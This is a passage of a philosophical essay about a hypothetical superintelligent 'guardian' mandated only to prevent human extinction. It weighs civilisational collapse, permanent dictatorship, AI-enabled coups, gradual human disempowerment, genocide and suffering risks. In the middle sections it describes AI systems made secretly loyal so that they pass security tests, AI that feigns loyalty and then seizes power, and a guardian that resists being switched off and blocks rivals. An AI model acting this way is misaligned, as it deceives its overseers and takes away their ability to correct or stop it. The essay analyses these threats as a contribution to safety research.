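Rodriguez's first analysis covers only one generation, but the survivors' difficulties would last longer. In an unrecovered collapse, humanity loses much of its economic and technological capability and never regains it. Bostrom points out that one might expect people to rebuild eventually, even after a global nuclear war, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain what would prevent rebuilding. He offers three possible explanations: the catastrophe destroys a resource that recovery depends on, the human gene pool deteriorates beyond repair, or someone discovers a way for tiny groups to bring down civilisation and nobody can erase that knowledge.

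Bostrom also describes recurrent collapse, a long cycle in which civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. This needs an even more unusual cause. It must be strong enough to bring down all of civilisation but too weak to kill everyone, and it must return each time people rebuild, whatever they have learned from the last collapse. He thinks the pattern becomes less likely with each further cycle, because sooner or later humanity either reaches technological maturity or collapses permanently.

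Extinction can be much more likely over repeated cycles of collapse than in the first cycle alone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each cycle has a 10 per cent chance of ending in extinction, a 30 per cent chance of ending in escape and a 60 per cent chance of leading to another cycle. Escape is three times as likely as extinction in each cycle, so the total risk of extinction is 25 per cent. A guardian that looked only at the first cycle would put the risk at 10 per cent.

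A trigger rule also needs a time horizon. People who never regained advanced technology might never leave the Earth, which Bostrom notes may become uninhabitable in about a billion years as the sun grows brighter. A guardian that looks that far ahead would count an unrecovered collapse as a delayed extinction, while one that looks ahead only a century would give the same collapse little weight.

The horizon also matters on shorter timescales. In 2022 Rodriguez published a rough draft on whether a collapse would lead to permanent technological stagnation, and warned that parts of it were likely to be substantially wrong. She considered a pessimistic case in which the survivors' descendants return to hunting and gathering and must repeat both the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The agricultural revolution seems easier to repeat. People in several regions invented agriculture independently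 after the last glacial period ended about 11,700 years ago, which suggests that it mainly needs a suitable climate.

The industrial revolution happened only once. Some historians think that the Roman Empire or Song-dynasty China came close to one earlier, and others think that Britain had a rare combination of coal, high wages, colonies and a culture of invention. We can't tell from a single event how rare the conditions were. Rodriguez's best guess was that they arise once every 10,000 years, and her pessimistic guess was once every 90,000 years. She then assumed that leftover books, tools and knowledge would make recovery 3 to 90 times faster than humanity's first industrialisation. Her best guess for the recovery time was 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic guess was 1,000 to 33,000 years.

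She turned these times into odds by comparing them with the risk of natural extinction, which she put at 1 in 870,000 per year based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived natural threats. This gave humanity a 97 to 99.99 per cent chance of recovering. In this calculation, humanity fails to recover only if a natural disaster kills everyone first. That leaves out the weapons that worried her readers, as well as the possibility of an unrecovered collapse, in which people survive indefinitely but never rebuild.

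Even so, the pessimistic estimate is a 3 per cent chance of extinction over tens of thousands of years. A guardian with a 1 per cent threshold would stop a war that was certain to cause such a deep collapse, provided it looked that far ahead and ignored its own ability to help. It might well permit the same war if it looked ahead only one generation.

Rodriguez became more pessimistic after writing the draft, mainly because of climate change. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years. That would be the explanation Bostrom asks for, because the survivors could have every book and tool they needed and still be unable to grow enough food to support specialists.

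### What Parfit's comparison supports

Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. His comparison looks like the natural defence of a guardian that permits collapse. With eight billion people alive, the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war is 7.92 billion deaths. The difference between the two wars is another 80 million deaths, plus everyone who would have lived afterwards. On Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, the second difference is more than a million times larger than the first. Parfit made the same point by comparing humanity's possible history to a day, of which only a fraction of a second has passed.

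But Parfit was comparing the sizes of two losses. He did not claim that the smaller one was unimportant, and he agreed that the 99 per cent war would be worse than peace. Such a ranking helps someone decide where to spend limited money or effort. The guardian could prevent both wars, so it does not have to choose.

The comparison also depends on whether the survivors rebuild. In the introduction to *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, an interview published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the editors say that anyone who accepts Parfit's argument has a practical reason to care how likely humanity is to recover. If permanent collapse destroys nearly all of the future's value, and that value is equivalent to 10¹⁶ lives, then a one-in-a-million chance of permanent collapse is as bad as the loss of ten billion lives, which is more than the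 7.92 billion who die in the war itself. On Parfit's reasoning, that chance would be enough to condemn the 99 per cent war even without counting the people it killed.

A defender of the guardian could reply that permanent collapse need not destroy so much. Rodriguez cites estimates that the Earth could support about ten million hunter-gatherers, but perhaps as many as three billion subsistence farmers. If humanity fell back to farming and stayed there for a billion years, it could still produce all of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives. If it fell back to hunting and gathering, about 99 per cent of those lives would never exist. Someone who cared only about the number of people who ever live on Earth would therefore have much less reason to prevent a collapse into farming than to prevent extinction.

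Few people who find Parfit persuasive count in this way. Parfit himself was concerned with the rest of civilised history. Bostrom adds that technology could make lives much longer and better and let people settle other planets, where he calculates there is room for at least 10³⁴ years of human life. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks of humanity's future as a shared project that includes justice, scientific knowledge and art. A permanent collapse would destroy most of what these writers want to protect. Bostrom's rule of thumb is to maximise the probability of avoiding every kind of existential catastrophe, including permanent stagnation.

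A better defence is that extinction is certain to end humanity's future, while a collapse probably would not, since the survivors would have a good chance of rebuilding. This justifies spending much more effort on a threat of extinction than on an equally likely threat of collapse, but it does not justify ignoring collapse altogether. It might support a guardian that let the survivors try to recover by themselves and gave them seeds and textbooks if they failed. The extinction-only mandate does not authorise even that, unless the survivors are in danger of dying out.

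Someone might oppose extinction for the simpler reason that it kills people. For that person, a war that kills 99 per cent of the population is 99 per cent as bad as one that kills everyone. So neither concern for the living nor concern for the future gives the guardian a reason to permit the 99 per cent war. If there is a good reason, it must be about the guardian itself, such as the danger of giving a machine more authority than it needs.

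### A strict trigger or a wide mandate

The builders could try to keep the mandate narrow by choosing the strict rule. The guardian would then stay out of politics almost entirely. But it would also permit a nuclear war that killed 90 per cent of humanity, a collapse from which humanity never recovered, and perhaps a virus that left only 8,000 survivors, even though they would probably die out.

A more sensitive trigger would stop many of these disasters, but it would give the guardian much more to do. To keep the chance of extinction below 10 per cent over a thousand years, the guardian could allow a risk of only about 0.01 per cent per year, which is the risk from the single regional crisis in the example. If one such crisis happened every year, the guardian could not allow any other risk of extinction. It would then have to supervise relations between nuclear powers, research on dangerous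 viruses, and anything else that might lead to a collapse, which is much of the night watchman's work.

With a threshold of 0.1 per cent, in the middle of the range, the guardian would stop the war and leave the regional crisis alone. That seems about right, but it depends on the example's assumption that the war carries a 0.5 per cent risk of extinction. If the true risk were 0.05 per cent, the guardian would permit the war. The lives of 7.2 billion people would therefore depend on a forecast of what might happen to the other 800 million, and Rodriguez and her readers disagree by much more than the difference between those two risk figures.

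Even the wider mandate would not be a duty to protect people. A guardian with a very sensitive trigger would intervene in a border dispute between two nuclear powers because of a 0.01 per cent chance that humanity would eventually die out, but it would permit a genocide in a country without nuclear weapons as long as the killing was unlikely to spread.

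## Permanent dictatorship and permanent loss of control to AI

A world dictatorship could last forever without reducing the population. The guardian has no reason to act against a regime that feeds its subjects and keeps its most dangerous weapons secure, no matter how sensitive the guardian's trigger rule is.

Many tyrannies have outlived their founders without reaching lock-in, the point after which nobody can change an arrangement from within. A regime with a 1 per cent chance of falling in any given year will last a century on average, but its chance of lasting a thousand years is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would have to cut the annual risk to about 0.07 per cent. A locked-in regime would have to bring the risk close to zero and keep it there, so nothing that brought down earlier regimes could remain a serious threat to it.

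### How dictatorships have ended

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considers whether a totalitarian world order could be stable. In excerpts he posted on the blog Econlib (2005), he points out that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Military defeat ended Hitler's regime in less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives. Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky. If it was luck, later totalitarians could learn from history and stay in power indefinitely.

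Caplan thinks that how long a totalitarian regime lasts depends mainly on succession, because the state needs new leaders who still believe in it. A totalitarian state with freer neighbours must let its future leaders learn from those countries or fall dangerously far behind, but what the leaders learn tends to demoralise them. A world government would have no neighbours and "could permanently ignore the trade-off between stability and openness", according to a passage in *Global Catastrophic Risks by Nick Bostrom*, Nat Eliason's notes on the book containing Caplan's chapter. Caplan therefore sees great danger both in any technology that solves the succession problem and in any movement towards world government.

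80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives a similar list of causes, most commonly war, resistance and failed succession plans. In a later Econlib post (2008), Caplan gives a rough estimate of 5 per cent for the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. 80,000 Hours estimates the chance of stable totalitarianism at less than 1 per cent, using a calculation it calls highly simplified. Nobody has good evidence for either figure. But a guardian that would stop a war over a 0.5 per cent chance of extinction would not act to prevent such a government, even if it accepted Caplan's estimate.

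### How AI could make a dictatorship permanent

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that even dictators depend on other people. They need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and they can lose power when enough of these people refuse. The report considers AI that can control robots and outperform the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking. Such AI would let a ruler replace all the soldiers, officials and workers with machines loyal to one person.

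Defection and strikes would then hardly matter, because the regime would no longer need the people who might defect or strike. The ruler could even replace the allies who had helped in the coup. Loyal AI in government could also make it much easier to watch opponents, censor them and spread propaganda. The book that contains Caplan's chapter also suggests, in a passage Nat Eliason quotes, that a government with complete control over babies' genes might produce a population docile enough to make totalitarianism stable.

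AI systems could appear to obey the law until the day of a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the head of an AI company uses obedient AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to that person. That generation builds the same loyalty into its successors, and the armed forces eventually deploy some of them after they pass security tests. These systems would not need to control the whole military, because coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening.

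The coup's leaders would no longer be in danger of foreign defeat if the coup took place in the country with the most advanced AI. Forethought thinks very rapid progress might make this country so dominant that they could effectively take control of the rest of the world. There may also be a slower route that needs no coup. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but severe outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the global economy in very few hands and breaks democratic institutions.

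A ruler could also address succession by instructing AI systems to preserve and pursue the regime's goals far into the future. Forethought suggests that coup leaders might stay in power indefinitely this way. A human heir may abandon those goals, but the regime can compare an AI system with a stored original and restore it whenever the two differ.

It is much less clear how long this would work. Cold Takes argues that this century may be the most important in history, partly because AI could make societies stable for billions of years. But its post *Weak point in "most important century"* describes this lock-in as one of the weakest points of the argument, and says that no in-depth technical report supports it. Perfect copies would not guarantee a stable regime, since instructions that suited the founder's world might work badly in a very different one. But the guardian would also permit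 a regime that lasted only ten thousand years, which would still be a disaster for the people living under it.

### The guardian as the regime's protector

The extinction-only guardian takes away some of the weapons a regime's opponents could have used, so they are somewhat less free to fight than they would be under a guardian that ignored politics.

Suppose rebels face a robot army and decide that their only hope is to capture the regime's nuclear missiles. The guardian estimates that the fighting has a 0.2 per cent chance of ending in human extinction. If its threshold for intervening is 0.1 per cent, it stops the rebels but leaves the regime's cameras, prisons and robot police in place, because these do not endanger the species.

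The same thing could happen while a regime was still rising. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* warns that its scenario could tempt countries behind in the AI race to start a nuclear war, if the alternative was letting an enemy gain a decisive advantage. A guardian with a sensitive trigger would stop their missiles, and the enemy would gain the advantage. The guardian would also stop them from building a superintelligence that could overpower it, even if they only wanted to free themselves.

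A ruler who understood the mandate could exploit it, for example by connecting a doomsday weapon to a heart monitor so that any assassination would put everyone's life at risk. The guardian would then seem to have a duty to protect the ruler.

The best reply is to require the guardian to be strictly neutral, removing the means of causing extinction from whoever held them and otherwise taking no side. It would dismantle the doomsday weapon but would not protect the ruler. It would disable both the rebels' and the regime's missiles, and let the uprising continue with other weapons. Its limits on superintelligence would also apply to the regime. That could be a real protection, since Forethought considers the risk of a coup significantly higher when one AI project has much more powerful systems than its competitors.

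The guardian's neutrality would prevent most deliberate abuse of its mandate, but its restrictions would still hurt rebels more than the regime they are fighting. A regime with a million loyal robots can do without nuclear missiles, but those may be the only weapon that would work for the rebels. The robots and surveillance systems in Forethought's scenarios need only outperform human experts, so the guardian could ban every rival superintelligence and still leave the regime with all the AI it needed.

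The guardian takes away only those ways of fighting the regime that might kill everyone or that require an AI stronger than the guardian. The subjects lose little if strikes and mutinies still work, but if AI has already made those useless, they may lose their only remaining ways to resist.

### Whether the guardian would prefer a dictatorship

A guardian with a minimising rule might set up a dictatorship, not just shield one by accident. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) illustrates why with a scenario in which advanced biological weapons have given small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone. If countries form a strong world government, the chance of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1 per cent to zero. But it also locks in more authoritarian control and reduces cultural and moral diversity, which makes civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all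 future times.

The paper separates these two effects with a formula:

ΔEV = (Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b)

Here ΔEV is the change in expected value from an action, P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the value of the future if the world avoids it. x marks the action, and b marks the baseline without it. If bioterrorism is the only danger and a free future is worth 100 units, the first term is 0.01 × 100, a gain of 1 unit from greater safety. The second term is 1 × (95 − 100), a loss of 5 units from worse government. The world government therefore lowers expected value by 4 units.

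A minimising guardian would count the gain in safety and ignore the loss. Forethought uses the example to criticise Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. That rule would also favour the world government, because a 5 per cent loss is not drastic enough to count as a catastrophe. If the government became a permanent tyranny that destroyed nearly everything of value, Bostrom's rule would no longer favour it, but the guardian still would.

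Real dictatorships may not be safer. Bayesian Investor (2008), a review of the same book, reports a claim from the chapter on totalitarianism that such regimes are less likely to foresee disasters but in some ways better equipped to deal with those they take seriously. Their poor foresight would matter less if a guardian could do the forecasting, and the guardian might value a government that could act on a warning at once. But a dictatorship gives control of every dangerous weapon to one person, who may be reckless, or dying and indifferent to what happens to everyone else. The guardian could therefore judge a dictatorship to be either safer or more dangerous than the alternatives.

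A defender could reply that the guardian makes the dictatorship unnecessary. If it can stop 99 of every 100 attacks that would otherwise kill everyone, the risk without a world government falls from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, and authoritarian rule could reduce it only slightly further. A guardian that intervenes only when the risk exceeds 0.1 per cent would then leave the free world alone. A guardian that minimises the risk would still choose the dictatorship, because it is slightly safer and the guardian doesn't count the loss of freedom.

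So the objection holds if the guardian must minimise the risk of extinction, but mostly not if it only has to keep the risk below a threshold. Builders who still wanted to minimise the risk would have to forbid the guardian to install, support or remove governments, as the duty of neutrality would. The guardian would then have to accept some risks of extinction that it could have eliminated.

### The guardian as a lock-in

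Even if no dictator ever appeared, the guardian would itself be a form of lock-in. It would block rivals and resist being switched off, so nobody could change its aims unless its builders had provided a way to do so.

Caplan's warning about world government also applies to the guardian. He described a scenario he called particularly scary, in which exaggerated fears of doomsday become the rationale for uniting the world and the union turns totalitarian. On Econlib, he advised people who want countries to unite against threats to humanity to consider whether "unification itself is the greater threat". The guardian would be a world authority with that same rationale, though it would not collect taxes or enforce an ideology.

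According to the night-watchman proposal, the machine need not lock in much. It would not decide how to divide up the universe, for example, and people could make the lasting decisions later, when they were wiser and more secure. This defence seems to suit the extinction-only guardian even better, because it has even fewer duties. If all it made permanent was the survival of some human beings, few people would object.

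The guardian would also make permanent its builders' definition of "human", the surveillance of laboratories, and the limits on other AIs. The night watchman proposal concedes that some ways of specifying the night watchman's role could lock in more than intended. For example, a mandate that named the United States and China might keep both countries important long after most people had left them, as if a treaty that gave the Vatican great power were still in force today.

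One reader of the proposal argued that countries now negotiate knowing that war is available as a last resort, so if a machine bans war, the new last resort matters a great deal. The extinction-only guardian would ban only the most dangerous wars, but this would still change which countries prevail in disputes. A small country might deter a large neighbour by threatening a nuclear war that could destroy them both and perhaps everyone else. If the guardian would certainly stop such a war, the threat is worthless, and the country with the larger conventional army gains an advantage for as long as the guardian exists.

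The defence also depends on the night watchman's duty to prevent other people's lock-ins, which is likely to keep open the decisions it postpones. The extinction-only guardian would lock in very little itself, but without that duty it would leave those decisions to whoever could seize them first, and it would not stop a dictator from locking in everything else.

### Giving up control without a coup

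A ruler who replaced everyone with AI might not stay in charge. Forethought notes that if the AI were only pretending to be loyal, the coup might succeed only until the AI took power for itself. Humans would then be disempowered, meaning they would remain alive but permanently lose control over their future. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical superintelligence that disempowers humanity and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves Homo sapiens as people have conserved giant pandas. This would be an existential catastrophe, but the extinction-only guardian would permit it.

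*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humans could lose control even if no AI tried to take it. According to the paper, economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems depend on human work, so they cannot neglect human needs for long. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century.

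AI could weaken both kinds of influence. If it did nearly all work better and more cheaply, most people would lose their wages and their power as consumers and strikers. Companies that insisted on close human supervision would lose business to companies that didn't. People would stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, making it even harder for them to compete. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens.

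Each of these changes would make the others harder to resist. For example, voters might ask the state to protect human jobs, but companies that profited from AI could use their growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could lose control even if every AI system did what its designers intended. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

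Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably on investments or a basic income, while nearly all economic activity comes to serve AI operations that mean nothing to them. The guardian would never act in this case. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and the economy stops maintaining the infrastructure that keeps people alive. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly lead to extinction, so the guardian would eventually have to act.

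However, the guardian might wait a long time to act, because a slow rise in food and electricity prices would not trigger the strict rule, and each step might be too small to cross a threshold. When it did act, it would not have to restore people's influence. Under the rule of using the smallest intervention that works, it could reserve enough land and electricity for 40,000 people, who would live much like the pandas.

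Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that humanity would drift into this without a major struggle. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the danger worse, and leave out the conflict and organised opposition that could slow or reverse it. People respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to its actual effects. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. The expectation of very powerful AI could likewise cause an upheaval, which Jedlička calls a social singularity, before the AI arrived.

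Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect it to fail because companies and states would use AI to shape opinion and make it harder for people to organise. They also point out that even the worst societies of the past relied on human beings, which limited how badly those societies could treat them. This weakens Jedlička's appeal to history, since the people who steered earlier technologies could withhold their labour. Jedlička's criticism is more convincing about the early years of the transition, when workers and voters would still have some leverage.

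In that struggle, the guardian would allow strikes, elections and laws against AI, but it would not allow a war over data centres if the war might cause extinction. Stopping such a war without addressing the grievance behind it would remove some of the negative feedback that Jedlička's argument relies on. People who trusted the guardian to keep humanity alive might also worry less about AI and begin to resist too late.

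A reader of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* thought gradual disempowerment could still happen under the night watchman, but that enforced peace might make the problem easier to solve by reducing the pressure on states to compete economically. The extinction-only guardian would not reduce that pressure, because it permits ordinary wars. A country that refused to hand its economy and army over to AI could still lose a war to one that had.

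### Which takeovers the guardian would stop

The guardian has reason to stop a takeover only if the takeover might lead to extinction directly or make the guardian unable to prevent extinction later.

| Takeover | What the guardian does |
|---|---|
| A superintelligence tries to kill everyone | Stops it |
| A superintelligence that could overpower the guardian promises to keep humans alive | Stops it, unless the guardian can be sure of the promise |
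| AI systems much weaker than the guardian seize every government and keep humans alive | Permits it |
| A dictator uses loyal AI to rule the world | Permits it |
| A dictator or an AI tries to take over the guardian or cut off its power supply | Stops it |
| People gradually hand control to AI and remain well off | Permits it |
| People gradually hand control to AI and can no longer feed themselves | Keeps at least a self-sustaining population alive |

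Any of these rulers, human or artificial, could study the mandate in advance. A ruler who would otherwise have killed everyone would learn to spare a self-sustaining population and leave the guardian alone. The mandate would then have saved the species, but the ruler would also know from it exactly how much cruelty the guardian would permit.

Under its mandate, the guardian's power matters only as a means of preventing extinction. If a rival superintelligence could prove that it would prevent extinction at least as reliably, the guardian would have no reason to resist it. The rival could do anything else it wanted with humanity, as long as enough people stayed alive. In practice, such proof might be impossible to obtain, so the guardian would probably keep blocking its rivals. Its reason would be that it could not trust them to keep humans alive, since it would have no objection to humans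 losing their freedom.

A gradual takeover could threaten the guardian as well. Millions of AI systems, each much weaker than the guardian, might together control enough factories and computing power to overwhelm it. The guardian could limit the growth of the AI economy, which would also preserve some human influence, or it could improve itself fast enough to stay ahead, as the night watchman would. The rule of using the smallest intervention that works favours self-improvement, because it interferes with fewer people than rationing the world's computers. The AI economy would then keep growing, and people would continue to lose control of it.

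## Mass suffering and atrocity among survivors

The guardian would permit a future full of suffering as readily as one in which people lose control of their future but live in comfort. People might murder, enslave or starve each other, or mistreat animals or software that can feel. Suffering might even spread through space on a far larger scale than anything in history. The guardian would ignore all of this unless it endangered the survival of the species.

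### Genocide, slavery and famine

Suppose a government sets out to kill a minority of two million people. The guardian reads the orders on the day they go out. It could jam the army's radios and disable its trucks without hurting anyone, but it does nothing, because two million deaths in a population of eight billion do not make extinction more likely. It would also do nothing if the government blocked the roads and let the minority starve, or enslaved them, since slavery might not reduce the population at all.

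The mandate does not specify which humans must survive. One nation could exterminate its neighbours one by one, and the guardian would permit each genocide until too few people might remain to sustain the species. If the killers numbered a million, the guardian might never intervene, because they could sustain the species themselves.

A guardian that intervenes at even a small risk of extinction might help the victims, because the killers could not keep foreign rescuers out by threatening a nuclear war that might kill everyone. But a government with a dozen warheads could destroy several cities without endangering the species, so its threats would still deter rescuers.

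Critics dispute the idea that genocide is a lesser disaster than extinction. In 2002 Bostrom gave genocide as an example of a "local terminal risk", one that destroys a people but not humanity. He wrote that from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the worst catastrophes of the past were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that genocide is an existential risk even by Bostrom's own definition. According to the chapter, people who commit genocide want to remake the human condition permanently by removing some ways of being human from the Earth, and this removal is a permanent loss of human potential even if other people survive.

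The chapter draws on the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who thought that totalitarian regimes used concentration camps to test changes in human nature. It also cites the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who points out that colonialism has already put Indigenous peoples through the ecological collapse, relocation and cultural disintegration that others now dread from climate change. The chapter criticizes a graph of world population that Bostrom published in 2013, in whose caption he observes that the Holocaust and two world wars "scarcely register". A guardian that judges the state of humanity by counting living people would also barely notice these events.

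A defender of Bostrom can reply that he was sorting disasters by how far they spread and whether humanity could recover, not by how wicked they are. The same passage calls them tragic for the people affected. The chapter reports that a March 2020 search of the academic database Scopus found 7,166 papers on genocide and 100 on human extinction. It uses these figures to show how much scholarship Bostrom's field ignores, but they also suggest that extinction needed a field of its own.

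That reply defends a division of labour among scholars, where others can still study genocide if one group of researchers leaves it out of its subject. It does little to defend the guardian, because the most powerful agent in the world lets genocide happen if its builders leave it out of the mandate.

The builders could redefine extinction to include the destruction of any people, but they would then have to define "a people", and the guardian would still permit a massacre of political opponents who belonged to no single group. A separate duty to stop mass killing would be clearer, so the critics have a good argument for a wider mandate but a weaker one for changing what "extinction" means. As with the 99 per cent war, anyone defending the narrow mandate has to argue either that giving the guardian the authority to stop genocide would be dangerous, or that the guardian bears no responsibility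 for failing to intervene.

### Animals and sentient software

A guardian that only prevents human extinction would not protect farmed animals under any of the definitions of extinction. In an introduction to large-scale risks of suffering, Baumann (2017) points out that industrialisation multiplied the number of animals that people raise and kill, often in deplorable conditions. Most people do not want animals to suffer, but suffering is a by-product of producing the food they want. Baumann concludes that technological capacity and indifference are enough to cause suffering on an enormous scale, even without malice.

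Software could also suffer on a large scale if some programs turn out to be sentient. Companies might run huge numbers of them because they are useful, much as farmers breed animals. Nobody has a reliable test for sentience in systems very different from human brains, and people may find it hard to sympathise with such alien minds. Baumann compares this to the thousands of years in which many philosophers and scientists failed to recognise that animals are sentient.

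A guardian that used the species definition would ignore these programs. The value definition counts intelligent and sentient successors as humanity. If sentient programs had replaced everyone and lived in constant pain, a guardian using this definition would count that as survival and do nothing about the pain. If the last of the programs tried to delete themselves, it would have to stop them.

The guardian might also cause suffering itself. Bostrom uses the term "mindcrime" for harm that a superintelligence does to sentient simulations within its own thinking. If the guardian forecast wars by simulating people in great detail, the simulated people might be sentient. If they were, a thousand such forecasts with eight billion people each would put eight trillion minds through a war. The rule of using the smallest effective intervention would not prevent this unless the builders counted a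 simulation as an intervention.

### Suffering on an astronomical scale

Researchers call the worst possibilities suffering risks, or s-risks. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) defines them as risks of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means relative to the future suffering that people should expect and could influence. Baumann's later definition, quoted in Knutsson's *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025), instead requires severe suffering on an astronomical scale that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far.

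If people should expect the future to contain a trillion times as much suffering as the past, a disaster that caused a thousand times as much suffering as all of history might be an s-risk under Baumann's definition but not under Althaus and Gloor's.

An s-risk can also occur in a future that is good overall. Althaus and Gloor imagine an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones. They class this event as an s-risk but not an existential risk, because only one being in ten billion is unhappy.

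DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* divides s-risks by cause into incidental, agential and natural ones. An incidental s-risk is a side effect. For example, an AI might settle thousands of planets with worker robots that feel pain, because pain makes them slightly more efficient. An agential s-risk is deliberate, as when one side in an interstellar conflict creates billions of suffering minds to extort concessions from a more compassionate enemy. A natural s-risk arises without any agent causing it. Wild animals living and dying in misery on many planets could be one example.

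The guardian would stop the AI in the first example if that AI was powerful enough to threaten the guardian or meant to kill everyone, but it would permit the same robots if a human company built them.

### When survival could be worse than extinction

If some of these futures are worse than extinction, a machine that guarantees survival could do more harm than good.

1. Some possible futures contain more bad than good.
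2. They are probable enough to matter.
3. The guardian removes extinction but none of these futures.

The Center on Long-Term Risk compares efforts to prevent extinction to buying lottery tickets. A few tickets lead to something close to utopia, others to a great deal of happiness mixed with serious suffering, and some to suffering on an unprecedented scale. The guardian would ensure that humanity survived, but it would not improve the future that followed.

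Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has a 20 per cent chance of going extinct without a guardian, and that extinction has a value of zero. If humanity survives, it has a 90 per cent chance of a good future worth 10 units and a 10 per cent chance of a terrible one worth −100. The expected value of survival is then 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100, or −1. Without the guardian, the overall expected value is 0.8 × −1, or −0.8. With the guardian, survival is certain and the overall expected value falls to −1.

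More generally, let p be the chance of a terrible future if humanity survives, B how bad that future would be, and G how good the future would be otherwise. Preventing extinction lowers expected value when pB is greater than (1 − p)G.

| Chance of a terrible future, given survival | How bad it must be for the guardian to lower expected value |
|---|---|
| 10% | More than 9 times as bad as the good future is good |
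| 1% | More than 99 times |
| 0.1% | More than 999 times |

B depends on how much suffering the terrible future contains and how much that suffering matters compared with happiness. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls the second factor a "normative exchange rate". If the terrible future would contain as much suffering as the good one would contain happiness, someone who accepted the 10 per cent figure would object to the guardian only if they gave suffering more than nine times the weight of happiness.

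Scoring extinction as zero leaves out the deaths of everyone alive when it happens. If those deaths count as a loss of 2 units, the expected value is −1.2 without the guardian and −1 with it. The argument therefore works only if the future suffering outweighs billions of deaths in the present.

### How bad a future can be

Almost anyone can accept the first premise in an extreme case. Knutsson describes a world that contains only torment and slaughter, where every victim is innocent and begs to die, and an empty planet would be better than that. People disagree about futures that contain both misery and happiness. If happiness and suffering have equal weight, a future with 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ unhappy ones is very good. Suffering-focused ethics gives priority to reducing suffering. On its strictest versions, no amount of happiness can make up for the worst pain, so an empty universe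 would be better than that future too.

Knutsson supports this priority with an example about driving. A driver rushing an injured person to hospital may put pedestrians at slightly greater risk to save the passenger from chronic pain. It would be much harder to justify the same risk just to intensify somebody's pleasure, which Knutsson calls a pure benefit because it does not reduce anything bad. In his view, people who keep humanity going for the sake of future happiness expose others to a risk of extreme suffering for a pure benefit. The victims cannot consent, and they would not have had a chance of the benefit, because a good future and a terrible one would contain different people.

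This argument has less force against a guardian that stops a deadly virus, since saving billions of living people is not a pure benefit. Knutsson would treat the deaths in an extinction like those in any other mass killing. The argument has more force against a guardian that raises children from stored cells after everyone has freely chosen to have none. But it also counts somewhat against ordinary parents, who expose their children to risks without consent. Many people will see that as a reason to doubt it.

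Some philosophers think humanity's survival matters apart from how happy people are. Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?* (2024), reports Johann Frick's view that humanity has "final" value, as great works of art and wonders of nature do. Such a value would count in favor of survival, but it would have to be enormous to justify the worst futures. Knutsson compares accepting people's suffering for the sake of such a value to accepting the deaths of innocent people for national glory.

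### Whether survivors could put things right

The argument from option value favours keeping humanity alive until people know enough to decide whether it should continue. Extinction is final, but survivors might be able to repair a bad world. If they concluded that it was beyond repair, they could still decide to end it.

The option value argument is fairly convincing for many atrocities. Later generations can abolish slavery and end a famine, though they cannot bring back the victims of a genocide. The argument is much less convincing for s-risks. As *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* points out, the inhabitants of a terrible world are unlikely to have both the power and the will to reflect carefully and change course. A world whose inhabitants had both would probably not be so terrible. Once civilisation has spread to other stars, distance alone might keep its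 parts from agreeing on anything.

Even Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, consider the option value argument weak. They expect most future harm to come from indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than people would today. Gloor finds the argument somewhat stronger, because later generations will know more about the world and may still have some dangers to reduce.

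The guardian would weaken the argument further. Survivors could still free slaves or stop settling other planets, but the guardian would overrule them if they chose extinction. It would also prevent accidental extinction. A terrible world that would otherwise destroy itself within a few centuries might last as long as is physically possible, although a good world would last longer too.

### How likely the worst futures are

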